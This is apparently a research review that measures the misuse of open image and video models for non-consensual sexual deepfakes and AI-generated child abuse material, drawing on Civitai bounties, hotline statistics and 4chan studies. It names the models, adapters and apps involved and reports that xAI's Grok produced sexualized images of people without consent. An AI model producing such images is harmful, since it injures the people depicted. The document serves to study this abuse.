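Uploads show what people with the skill to make models chose to share. In the autumn of 2023, Civitai added bounties, which let users without that skill or the time describe what they wanted and offer Buzz for it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 of these requests, dated from October 15, 2023 to January 30, 2025. About 62% asked for an adapter and 30% for finished images. Requesters had awarded the payment in 84% of cases.

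The researchers classified 48% of requests as NSFW. Requesters usually attached sample pictures, and 43% of requests included at least one that Civitai had rated R or higher. The researchers used GPT-4.1, a language model, to identify the rest from their text. The weekly NSFW share rose throughout the period and passed half by September 2024. It was highest among requests for video, at 69%.

Of the 4,847 requests, 323 asked for the likeness of a real person. Of those, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. The other two named a group or nobody in particular. Actors and actresses were again the largest category by far, followed by influencers. Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit.

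This number is almost certainly too low. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most graphic pictures, so the researchers searched the NSFW requests for real people by title and description only, and would have missed anyone identified only by a photograph. They also gave each request a single label, and "human deepfake" took priority over "NSFW". If a requester asked for nudes in the text but attached modest sample pictures, the request would have been among the 299 counted as safe for work. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that some requests belonged in more than one category.

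Requesters also had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai did not allow sexual depictions of real people. The site put a notice stating this rule on requests it recognized as involving a real person, but the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 explicit requests. In August 2024 the site prohibited requests for real people altogether, though some continued to appear.

Participation was uneven here too, but less so than among uploaders. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake requests, 53% of the safe-for-work ones and 49% of the NSFW ones. Ghosh and colleagues summarize this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality:

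G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of requests from user i, and n is the number of users. The formula adds up the differences between every pair of users and scales the result, so that 0 means everybody posted the same number of requests and values near 1 mean one person posted nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.45 for deepfakes, 0.41 for safe-for-work requests and 0.37 for NSFW requests. Deepfake requests were the most concentrated among users and NSFW requests the least, but the differences are modest.

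Requesters paid an average of $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for others, with totals of about $13,800 and $13,500 respectively. These figures are minimums because some requesters arranged further payments in the comments. The average payments are small for skilled work, but more than a hundred times the average tip on a "Celebrity" model.

Unlike uploads, requests show which tools people wanted but could not find, and what they wanted them for, before anyone had made them. Requests also point to models that never became public. Civitai told Goldman that only the person who posted a bounty could see the entries, so a model made to order would appear in the public counts only if someone chose to share it.

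Bounties can also reveal unusual targets. When the feature was new, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described requests almost exclusively for women, including at least one private person with no significant online presence. In four of the requests that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the requesters claimed that the target was themselves or a spouse. One made this claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody could check such a claim, and the supposed spouse had no way to confirm or deny it.

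The demand existed before the feature launched. According to AIPressRoom, Maier had the idea in December 2022, because people were already contacting model makers on Discord and the payment site Patreon and offering tips for things they wanted. He did not say what they were asking for. People were trading in custom models within weeks of the site's opening, almost a year before anyone could count the trade.

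### Why the figures seem to disagree

| Study | Material | Sexual content | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 87,042 models and 2.7 million images, to December 2023 | 9% of models flagged NSFW; 72% of images with a sexual tag | 15.5% of models flagged |
| Wagner and Cetinic | 231,252 models and other add-ons and 40.6 million images, to December 2024 | 12% of images above PG in the first month, 80% in the last | 33,804 adapters, or 15.3% |
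| Hawkins and colleagues | 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai, to December 2024; 15,349 models from two hubs labeled by hand | 14.5% of "Celebrity" models tagged "sexy", 0.1% tagged "nsfw" | 96% of the deepfake models in the hand-labeled group depict women |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 4,847 paid requests, October 2023 to January 2025 | 48% of requests | 323 requests, 24 of them explicit |

The studies defined sexual content differently. Wei and colleagues reported that 72% of images had a sexual theme, but Wagner and Cetinic's monthly figures to the end of November 2023 add up to 52% above PG. The higher figure is based on tags, many of them added by image-recognition software, and a single tag such as "sexy attire" was enough for an image to count as sexual. Tags also inflate the count of models that depict real people. In Wei and colleagues' data, 23.5% of models were deepfakes by theme,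 compared with 15.5% by the site's own mark, because the theme included loose tags such as "realism" and "model". The site's marks are the better guide in both cases.

The 80% for images and the 48% for requests are also based on different thresholds. Wagner and Cetinic counted content rated PG-13 or higher, while Ghosh and colleagues counted only content rated R or higher. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between images and requests, but nobody has published figures that would allow a fair comparison.

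There were only 24 explicit deepfake requests, compared with more than 34,000 deepfake models available to download. By the time requests began, users could download models of thousands of celebrities for free, so they had no reason to pay for one unless the person was missing or the existing models were poor. The models also did not need to be explicit, because users could combine them on their own computers with a base model that generates nudity. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as a loophole in Civitai's rules, which covered the sample pictures but not what the model could do.

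Their "Celebrity" models fit that explanation. Only 46 were tagged "nsfw" and 77 "nude", but 4,998 were tagged "sexy" and 2,975 "pornstar". One uploader wrote in the model's description that the training pictures were NSFW and that the results would lean the same way.

Deepfake models were numerous but individually not very popular. In Wei and colleagues' data, they averaged 582 downloads, against 1,539 for other models, and a typical one had produced 7 posted images, compared with 16 for other models. Models flagged as NSFW had far more downloads and posted images than average. This pattern would be expected if sexual content appeals to many users but each particular face appeals to only a few. A deepfake model's low popularity does not reduce the harm to the person depicted, because one determined user is enough to cause it.

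### What tags and downloads cannot prove

Download counts don't show how many images people made with a model, or how many of those images were abusive. One person may download a model and never use it, while another might make a thousand images from a single copy. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not assess how realistic or sexual the results were. None of the teams could establish whether the people depicted had agreed to it, although Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any description they read.

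Posted images are poor evidence of how people used the models. Civitai had marked as NSFW about 10% of the images that Wei and colleagues traced to models of actresses. That figure may understate sexual use, because the site prohibited sexual images of the actresses and people who made them had good reason to keep them elsewhere. Most of the permitted images weren't posted either. Maier put the number of images generated on the site at 3 million a day in December 2023, when about 21,000 a day were posted, according to Wagner and Cetinic's records. Researchers could therefore see less than 1% of what people generated on the site, and nothing that they generated at home.

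*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) provides better evidence of use because it examines 4chan communities that openly make fake nudes. Members had shared 864 adapters of particular individuals, nearly 60% of all the fine-tuned sexual models in the study. Almost all the models circulated through one archive site, and 99.6% of those in the archive had originally come from Hugging Face or Civitai. People therefore used at least some of the apparently innocent likenesses on the hubs to make sexual images. The study does not show what proportion of the hubs' roughly 34,000 likenesses people used in this way.

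Public records also omit whatever a site blocks. In October 2024 Civitai reported to Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, that it had prevented more than 400 attempts to upload models optimized for making child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic images of children on the site, so a timeline based on public uploads would show no sign of this misuse there.

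### The site's defense

Maier said most people on Civitai were hobbyists making things such as fan fiction, anime characters and fashion pictures. He told Goldman, in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai, an AI platform accused of deepfakes*, that the bad actors were "such a small portion" of its users but made the site an easy target. The company also objected to 404 Media's estimate that 60% of its content was NSFW. That figure came from 50,000 images in June 2023, when the site's image generator was still in internal testing. The company said less than 20% of what users posted was rated PG-13 or above.

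The evidence supports the first part of the defense fairly well. Nearly two-thirds of the models in Wei and colleagues' study were about fictional characters and entertainment, and about 85% depicted no real person. Much of the sexual material was drawn or invented, and legal for adults to make. Maier also argued that hobbyists who trained models for pornography had improved how models draw human bodies in general, which helped everyone else.

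The figure of 20% is much harder to accept. By the site's own ratings, 56% of the images posted that December were PG-13 or above, and the monthly share never fell below 41% after December 2022. The company may have defined posted content differently or used ratings that it later revised. An angry user quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* put the share at 90%, which was also wrong for 2023. The proportion of lawful activity doesn't show how much harm the rest did. Even if 85% of models were harmless in this respect, more than 30,000 were still likenesses of real people, and researchers found no sign that those people had consented.

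### What the records establish about order

The most reliable dates are for shared tools. By November 2022, within three months of Stable Diffusion's release and in Civitai's first month, someone had offered a model of a celebrity for download. Sexual images were also on Civitai that month. November was not the start of either practice, because the site was new and its users brought models and habits from Reddit, Discord and Hugging Face. People could make the 4chan images of August 2022 without a shared tool.

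By February 2023, users were already posting more than 1,200 images a day rated above PG. Models of real people reached 13,516 by the end of that year, an average of about a thousand a month. By any threshold, both sexual images and models of real people became routine during 2023, the images probably in the first half of the year. The records do not show which came first. They also cannot date when people began combining the two to make sexual images of real people, which mostly happened out of public view.

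A broader survey suggests that the pattern extended beyond Civitai. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models that openly advertised something the hubs' rules prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947, counting copies and versions separately. The earliest, on Hugging Face, date from October 2022 and include models of characters from two Japanese franchises and a model for fetish images. Sexual content accounted for 76% of the total and copied characters or other intellectual property for 38%, with some models in both groups.

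Only 935 of these models were labeled as real-person likenesses, far fewer than the earlier studies found on Civitai alone. But the survey's data run to May 2026, a year after Civitai banned such models, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The search also missed models that their uploaders had described discreetly.

The team found few models for other harms: 20 for political misinformation, 14 for drugs and other regulated goods, and one for hate or extremism. It used about ten search terms for each category, so it searched roughly as hard for extremism as for pornography. The counts are strong evidence that hobbyists built and advertised few tools for these purposes, even after three and a half years, but weaker evidence that the harms themselves were rare. The Shizuoka flood pictures, for example, needed only a base model and a short prompt, so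 a model-sharing site would have no record of them.

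## When did the abuse reach children and private individuals?

Model hubs try to block child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so the evidence about it comes from hotlines and from researchers who study the forums where people trade it. Hotlines take reports of these images and ask websites to remove them.

### The first records of AI-generated CSAM

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which runs a British hotline, began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023, and its analysts saw their first examples that spring. According to IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), these were easy to recognize as AI-generated because backgrounds did not line up and body parts were missing or misshapen. Half a year later, even trained analysts could not tell the best of the new images from photographs.

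On June 24, 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn published *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023). The report found that people were making CSAM with models and techniques that the open-source community had developed for realistic adult images. Thorn estimated at the time that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the files in a sample of communities devoted to child sexual abuse. That share had grown steadily since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was released.

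In the podcast interview *How to Fight Computer-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Rozenshtein, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), Thiel said that such material was "almost non-existent" in 2022, although people had tried to make it. He said it rose markedly in 2023, after Stable Diffusion 1.5 had attracted a large community and the cost of retraining a model had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars or more to a few hundred.

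The earliest large count comes from the IWF's study of one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet reached through software that hides users' identities. Analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted there in September 2023. They set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts then spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing the remaining 11,108, or about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,978 of these (27%) criminal under UK law, of which 2,562 were realistic enough to count as photographs and 416 looked more like drawings or cartoons. Citing 20,254 as the number of abuse images therefore overstates the finding almost sevenfold.

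AI-generated CSAM had reached sustained volume in at least one community by September 2023, about a year after Stable Diffusion's release. Data from one month on one forum can't show how common the practice was among offenders generally. A few regular users had posted large batches, and the forum's members preferred images of girls and less extreme material. AI images were still a small part of what people shared on such forums, but the activity was not isolated, since several long-standing forums had opened AI sections during 2023.

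### How a hotline counts

In its ordinary work between May and October 2023, by contrast, the IWF took action on just 15 reports that contained AI-generated CSAM.

A report to the IWF usually concerns a webpage, which may hold one image or thousands. A member of the public or a partner organization sends the report in, or an analyst finds the page by searching. An analyst then decides whether the image shows a child, breaks UK law and is realistic enough to fall under the law on photographs. If the page is illegal, the IWF seeks its removal. Roughly 100 reports in 2023 involved AI images of any kind, and most of them were legal.

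The IWF acknowledged that it could raise its figures by searching more. It had limited staff and had them search mainly where they were likely to find images of real abuse. It also has no authority to search private chats or most pages behind a paywall. A rise in its figures can therefore mean that offenders have made more material, analysts have searched more, or both.

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). If the forum from 2023 had kept up its September rate for a year, it alone would have produced about 31,000 realistic images. These figures do not mean that the problem shrank by three-quarters, because the first study counted everything on one forum, while the annual total counts what analysts dealt with during the year.

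Repeating the same kind of study gives a fairer comparison. Citi Newsroom reported that the IWF found 3,512 AI-generated images and videos of abuse in a 30-day review of a dark web forum in spring 2024. That is 18% more than in September 2023, though the earlier study counted only images. The number of videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Extra searching alone is unlikely to explain so large an increase, and open video models had improved greatly in the meantime.

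The American hotline, the CyberTipline, counts something different. It is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and receives most of its reports from technology companies, which can mark a report as involving generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

These numbers cover more than AI-generated CSAM, though many people read them as an explosion in it. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single box labeled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for different reasons. Some had found newly generated images. Others had received written requests for them, or had found old abuse images in data they were collecting to train a model.

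Amazon made 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. All of its reports came from scanning training data for matches with known abuse images, and none concerned AI-generated material. Many were probably also false alarms, because Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much. At least 78% of the AI-related reports from those six months therefore involved no AI-generated CSAM.

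NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts about 182,000 reports of people possessing AI-generated CSAM, generating it or trying to, excluding Amazon's submissions, which by then exceeded 1.1 million. Only about 7,000 of the 182,000 involved people who had generated or possessed such material. About 145,000 involved someone using AI on an existing abuse file, and 30,000 were attempts to generate new material.

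| Organization | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | May to October 2023 | Reports it acted on that contained AI-generated CSAM | 15 |
| IWF | September 2023 | Criminal AI images on one dark web forum | 2,978 |
| IWF | 30 days in spring 2024 | AI-generated CSAM images and videos on a dark web forum | 3,512 |
| IWF | 2025 | AI images and videos assessed as realistic abuse | 8,029 |
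| NCMEC | 2023 | Reports linked to generative AI | 4,700 |
| NCMEC | 2024 | Reports linked to generative AI | 67,000 |
| NCMEC | 2025 | Reports linked to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| NCMEC | 2025 | Reports of possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-generated CSAM | 182,000 |

NCMEC's reports are also better evidence about online services than about open models. Companies can report only what they see, so the reports miss images that people generate at home and never upload. NCMEC's staff have separately labeled more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated. Companies had labeled only about 11,000, so without the staff's review, much of this material would have gone unrecognized.

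### Did CSAM come later, or did people find it later?

The first recorded celebrity deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion date from August 2022, and the first recorded AI-generated CSAM from the spring of 2023. Some of that gap exists because celebrity fakes appeared on public message boards, where they were easier to find, while CSAM circulated in hidden forums. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports only in January 2023, so its figures could not have shown an earlier case.

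Thorn's estimate is more useful because it extends back to 2022. If the share of AI images had been growing since August of that year, someone must have been making them within months of the release, and possibly within weeks. Thiel's remark about attempts in 2022 supports this. The order of the first instances is therefore uncertain.

There is better evidence that the volume of CSAM grew later. Thorn found very little of it in 2022, but Reddit was already banning forums over suspected fake nudes of celebrities that August. The first examples the IWF saw were crude, which would be surprising if skilled offenders had been refining them for months. Even so, models of real people became routine on Civitai only during 2023, and CSAM had reached sustained volume on one forum by September, so the delay between the two was probably a matter of months.

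Offenders on the forums that the IWF studied overwhelmingly recommended an open model. They complained that online services blocked their requests, and regarded those services as a serious security risk. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe the arrival of open diffusion models as a step-change that let people with little technical skill misuse the technology.

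### From celebrities to classmates

Offenders' first AI depictions of children included known victims of past abuse and famous children, two groups who already had many pictures in circulation. Children with no public profile were also affected early. By October 2023, the IWF had seen fake nudes made from ordinary clothed photographs of children, and it warned of the danger to children whom offenders knew personally. Girls appeared in 99.6% of the realistic criminal images in its forum study and in 97% of all illegal AI images in 2025.

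Schools began reporting cases in the same year. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of nearly 90 schools in 28 countries where students had used AI tools to make sexual images of classmates since 2023. These cases had at least 600 known victims, more than 60 of them in one North American case. NCMEC separately identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and says the offender was often someone in the child's life. These counts are minimums, because a child may never learn that an image exists.

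The spread to private adults is harder to date. A journalist found a paid request on Civitai for a model of a private person in the autumn of 2023, but there was no large measurement until *From Celebrities to Anyone*. The researchers collected posts from 4chan's Adult Requests board between January 27 and March 8, 2026, and identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos. Non-celebrities were the subjects of about 56% of these and of 75% of the 16,876 requests on the board.

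The team contrasts its 56% with 4.7% in earlier research and concludes that the abuse has shifted toward ordinary people. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the earlier research included a study of a deepfake site that allowed only celebrities as targets. That study would have found few private individuals even if users had wanted to target them. The 56% is also approximate, since the software that separated celebrities from others was right for 88 of 100 test images.

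Medeiros and colleagues found a different pattern elsewhere on 4chan only months earlier. In a long-running discussion on the /b/ board from June to November 2025, their software labeled 6,098 posts as requests involving celebrities and only 190 as requests involving private individuals. The software analyzed only the text of posts, so it would have missed a request that consisted of little more than a photograph of someone's colleague. Still, the balance of victims seems to depend heavily on what a community is for. That discussion focused on sharing adapters, most of which depict famous people, while the Adult Requests board let anyone post a photograph and wait for a response.

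A "non-celebrity" may be a stranger with a small online following rather than someone the requester knows. Qualitative evidence helps clarify who the targets are. In *High risk, small platforms*, Oehmig (2026) analyzed 7,616 posts on 4chan for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies online extremism and abuse. She found many requests about family members, friends, colleagues and bosses, according to ISD's *4chan as origin point for dissemination of non consensual intimate imagery*.

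Private individuals are at risk from closed models as well. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines 50,000 conversations in which people on the social network X asked xAI's Grok for images. About 3% of the conversations produced a sexualized image of someone without their consent. Private individuals were 22.7% of those targeted, celebrities 23.9% and content creators 25.1%. The share of private individuals may be lower because users made these requests in public.

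The abuse had therefore reached private individuals by 2023, and by early 2026 they were the majority of targets in at least one large community. The evidence does not show when they became the majority, or whether they had always been the majority in places nobody studied.

### Adapters, photo editing and apps

Three kinds of tool produce these images, and they put different people at risk. Training an adapter is a lot of work for a single image of a coworker, but a celebrity's pictures are easy to collect and thousands of strangers may want the adapter. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 98.6% of the sexual adapters made for particular people depicted female celebrities.

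Photo editing needs only one picture of the target, because the software alters part of that picture or turns it into a short video without being trained on the person. Photo editing did more than personal fine-tuning to extend the abuse to people with few pictures online. The 4chan data fit this explanation. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity adapters, produced 36% of the fully generated images of celebrities but only 18% of the fully generated images of other people. Non-celebrities also made up a larger share of the videos (60%) than of the images (53%).

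Open models produced much of this material. The researchers used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item, and it attributed 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to a single open model. They excluded edited photographs from this analysis because the detector often misclassified them as real, so the role of open models is least certain for photo editing, the method that most threatens private people.

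Nudification apps sell such editing as a ready-made service, some for as little as six cents per image. DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes of women, appeared in 2019, before Stable Diffusion. NCMEC reports that classmates and peers often use apps of this kind, as one would expect, since teenagers can use them on a phone without training a model.

Nobody has established how many nudification apps run on open models. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 apps on Reddit and cite an investigation that found more than 100 in Apple's and Google's app stores. These figures count apps that people advertised or sold, and the forum studies did not confirm which model any of them used. Many may well use open models, since an operator can run one without an outside company's filters, but it would be a mistake to attribute all school cases to open weights until someone identifies the models.

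### How skilled users supply unskilled ones

Most people who want these images cannot make them. Medeiros and colleagues studied how they get help, using 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, from June 9 to November 21, 2025. They read several hundred posts to define the roles people played, then used software to label the rest of the 4chan comments and find mentions of apps on Reddit.

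The simplest form of help is to make an image for someone else. On the Adult Requests board, skilled users known as "wizards" answered at least 23% of requests. Sixty-one active providers who used a consistent name posted about a fifth of all the material examined in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, and one person posted 780 items. They seem to have wanted recognition, and some used their free work to attract paying customers. A few also influenced who became a victim, by accepting only requests for images of private individuals or by asking for the woman's name and how the requester knew her.

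On the /b/ board, by contrast, only 62 of 17,702 requests for images (0.4%) received an image in reply. The difference is partly due to method. Adult Requests looked for the same face anywhere in the discussion, while Medeiros and colleagues counted only replies and so would have missed some answers. But they also found that people on /b/ were more eager to share tools than to make images on request. Three-quarters of the requests for resources were for ways to make images themselves. Guides on the board led to 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities and no men.

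Some members also taught others. These "educators" wrote only 1.3% of the posts, but their posts drew more responses than most. Among the few users who posted under a name, 71 first joined the discussion and later posted their own images. Forty of them (56%) had exchanged messages with an educator before posting images. The researchers conclude that educators help move users from taking part in the discussion to making images.

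That is plausible, but the figure can't establish it. The study doesn't report how many people talked to educators and never made anything. People who had already decided to learn would also be the most likely to ask for advice. More than 95% of the posts were anonymous, so the 71 may not be typical.

Dark web forums work in much the same way, and one member with the skill to make a model can supply everyone who downloads it. An exploratory study by IPPPRI, a policing research institute at Anglia Ruskin University, found that members were teaching themselves to make AI-generated CSAM and encouraging others to do so. In 2023, the IWF counted just over 100 posts on one forum that claimed to share models for making it. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 models on one forum.

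People who wanted to buy a finished service used Reddit. In the six forums, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned a nudification app, and only one of them mentioned consent. Two-thirds included a referral link, which earned the poster free credits if someone else signed up or paid, so ordinary customers were advertising the apps. One post drew 380 further replies with referral links.

When one source of such images closes, people may turn to another. 4chan abruptly closed its Adult Requests board in May 2026, the same month that parts of a new American law on such images took effect. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* (2026) reports that the site's Technology board then had more than 36,000 posts about AI image tools between May 20 and September 8. Interest rose in late June and peaked in early August. Users shared dozens of guides, and newcomers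 replied that they wanted to make sexual images of real people.

Many of the 36,000 posts had nothing to do with abuse, and new model releases could explain some of the increase. But if Open Measures is right that part of the increase came from former requesters learning to make images in private, victims will become harder to count because there will be fewer public requests, which leave a record even if nobody answers them.

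### Effects on victims

In a Thorn survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, 84% said that a deepfake nude harms the person it shows. The survey measured what young people in general believe, so it can't show how badly or for how long victims suffer.

Hotlines hear more directly from those affected. NCMEC says many children and families have described profound effects, some of them devastating. Fake images circulate in schools and lead to bullying and harassment. In some blackmail cases, a child refuses to send a nude photograph, so the offender makes a fake one and threatens to share it unless the child sends real ones. Refusing, as adults usually advise, no longer protects a child from this kind of blackmail.

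Children who contact a hotline may be among the worst affected, so their accounts can't be taken as typical. But many victims say nothing. *From Celebrities to Anyone* notes that private individuals may stay silent to protect their privacy and have fewer people to help them than celebrities do.

AI can also harm people whose abuse ended years ago. Offenders train models on old photographs of known victims and use the models to produce new scenes, which add to the abuse material in circulation showing the survivor's face. The IWF's analysts sometimes realize that an image is artificial only because they recognize the child and know the event never happened.

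AI-generated CSAM harms real children when the images depict them or come from a model trained on real abuse, although some offenders argue that it hurts nobody. That argument is harder to test when the child is entirely invented, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues caution against assuming that such images are harmless. The IWF cites a survey by the Finnish organization Protect Children in which 37% of respondents said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing CSAM. The survey was about CSAM in general, and it doesn't show that viewing caused the contact. Realistic images of invented children also take up investigators' time, because police may search for a child who does not exist while another child needs their help.

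## Did later image and video models repeat the pattern, and how fast?

Most of the evidence so far concerns one family of models, Stable Diffusion. Its weights leaked before the release, and in August 2022 no hub devoted to image models existed. Later models came from other companies and reached communities that already had hubs, training software and plenty of experience. If sexual images and copied likenesses also followed those releases quickly, the pattern is less likely to be due to the unusual circumstances of Stable Diffusion's release. The later releases are not fully independent tests, though, because some of the same communities took up one model after another.

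### Flux and models of real people

Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model, in August 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that 29% of the Flux variants in its hand-labeled sample were deepfake models, compared with 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake models on Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| Deepfake models on Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) |
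| Models labeled sexual, both hubs | 411 of 10,991 (3.7%) | 208 of 4,358 (4.8%) |
| Downloads of the deepfake models on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

The proportion of Flux adapters on Civitai that depicted real people rose steadily after Flux's release and was 44.3% in December 2024. In about five months, the Flux deepfake models in the sample had gained almost as many downloads as the Stable Diffusion ones, some of which had been online much longer. Openly sexual models, by contrast, were only slightly more common for Flux.

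The two families are not perfectly comparable, partly because Hawkins and colleagues found models by searching for "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. Before Flux, most people on Civitai used some version of Stable Diffusion, so someone uploading an adapter of an actress had little reason to put "SD" in its name. Once Flux arrived, uploaders could add "Flux" to show users which base model an adapter needed. The search therefore probably missed more of the older likenesses, which would exaggerate the gap.

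Another of their rules, which excluded Civitai models with fewer than 250 total downloads, has the opposite effect. Flux adapters had had only a few months to reach that number, and deepfake models tend to have fewer downloads than other models, so the cutoff may have removed many of the newest deepfake models.

Across all of Civitai, the share of models depicting real people hardly changed during 2024. If Flux had made hobbyists in general more interested in real faces, that share should have risen. More likely, people who wanted realistic faces moved to Flux early, while those who drew anime characters stayed with older models. The 44.3% is therefore good evidence of what people used Flux for, but weaker evidence that Flux changed what the community wanted.

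Flux probably increased the number of likenesses, since uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in the month it came out. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to better image quality and to a newer design, the diffusion transformer, which they say made models easier to customize with adapters. Quality is the more convincing reason, because hobbyists were already customizing older models in large numbers.

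### HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1

Open video models took longer to become useful than image models. The best video generators were still closed when *HunyuanVideo* (Kong, 2024) presented a new model from the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent judged that its model equaled or surpassed the closed models. The company published the weights on December 3, 2024, and added a version that needed less memory on December 18 (Tencent, *HunyuanVideo*, 2024).

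On December 19, sixteen days after HunyuanVideo's release, technology24foryou's *A new, uncensored AI video model* (2024) reported that people had already run it on a home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. "Uncensored" in the headline describes what the model could produce, and doesn't establish that anyone had yet used it against a real person.

In February 2025, Alibaba released Wan 2.1, a video model that anyone could download and modify. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reported that hobbyists took about 24 hours to adopt it for pornography and had already shared dozens of short videos. The reporter also found that members of a Telegram channel devoted to non-consensual sexual images, where HunyuanVideo was already popular, were comparing the two models and admired how well Wan handled complicated movement.

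The first sexual variants of Wan appeared on Civitai within the same 24 hours. 404 Media identified two, each with hundreds of downloads and dozens of pornographic videos on its page. The earlier one's title was little more than the base model's name, so it may have been a copy of Alibaba's release that people used for pornography. The other was clearly built to depict a sexual act. Its maker listed it for both Wan and the older HunyuanVideo, which suggests that some of the work for HunyuanVideo carried over to Wan.

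These dates apply to pornography in general. Within a day of Wan's release, people who made non-consensual images were discussing it and sharing a video made with it. But that video came from Civitai, and nothing in the report shows that it depicted a real person. The first confirmed use of Wan against an identifiable victim is undated.

People can also use video models to make fake videos of a victim without a likeness adapter, the kind of tool that researchers counted for Stable Diffusion and Flux. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that a single picture was enough for a short video. Most of the videos it investigated came from mainstream commercial tools, which needed only the picture and a written description. Free models were more complicated to use, but had attracted hobbyists who wrote guides and built add-ons.

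Open weights were therefore not the only route to this abuse, and perhaps not the main one at first. They may have become more important later, since a single open model appears to have produced most of the sexual videos on 4chan's Adult Requests board in early 2026. The IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos also rose steeply in 2025, but nobody has published how many came from each model.

### Ten video models compared

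Kamachee and colleagues made the broadest comparison of open video models. They took every general-purpose video model on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before October 8, 2025, and grouped related versions into ten families. They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups to find those where they could count what people did with each family.

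Most sites had no usable counts, so the researchers used Reddit, Civitai, and a website that archives Civitai's models to avoid Civitai's moderation. On Reddit, they searched for each model's name in three general forums and three NSFW forums, each with more than 100,000 members. On Civitai and the archive, they counted models with the NSFW filter on and off. They also counted videos on Civitai, using three explicit search terms to find the NSFW ones.

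For each set of searches, they calculated a model's share of the NSFW results and its share of the ordinary ones, then divided the first by the second:

ratio = share of NSFW results / share of ordinary results

Each cell in the table gives the ordinary share, the NSFW share and, in brackets, the ratio of the second to the first. A ratio above 1 means a model is more prominent in sexual material than elsewhere.

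| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8%, 40.1% (2.54) | 41.2%, 62.0% (1.50) | 90.6%, 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0%, 45.5% (1.90) | 8.8%, 7.8% (0.89) | |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7%, 6.0% (0.70) | 23.7%, 15.9% (0.67) | 3.3%, 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 10.9%, 0.5% (0.04) | 2.5%, 5.9% (2.33) | 6.1%, 1.0% (0.17) |
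| SeedVR2 | 4.7%, 0% (0) | 0.2%, 0.1% (0.82) | |
| CogVideoX | 7.9%, 0.6% (0.08) | 0.8%, 0.7% (0.85) | 0.04%, 0.02% (0.61) |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.7%, 2.3% (0.30) | 5.6%, 4.0% (0.71) | |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.1%, 4.7% (0.46) | | |
| Cosmos | 6.0%, 0.1% (0.01) | 3.7%, 3.0% (0.83) | |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4%, 0.2% (0.05) | 13.6%, 0.7% (0.05) | |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately for NSFW content. The figures firmly support this only for Wan, which is above 1 in every column. Each of the other three is above 1 in one column and below 1 in the others. LTX-Video's share of NSFW models on Civitai and the archive was more than twice its ordinary share, but it almost never appeared in Reddit's NSFW forums.

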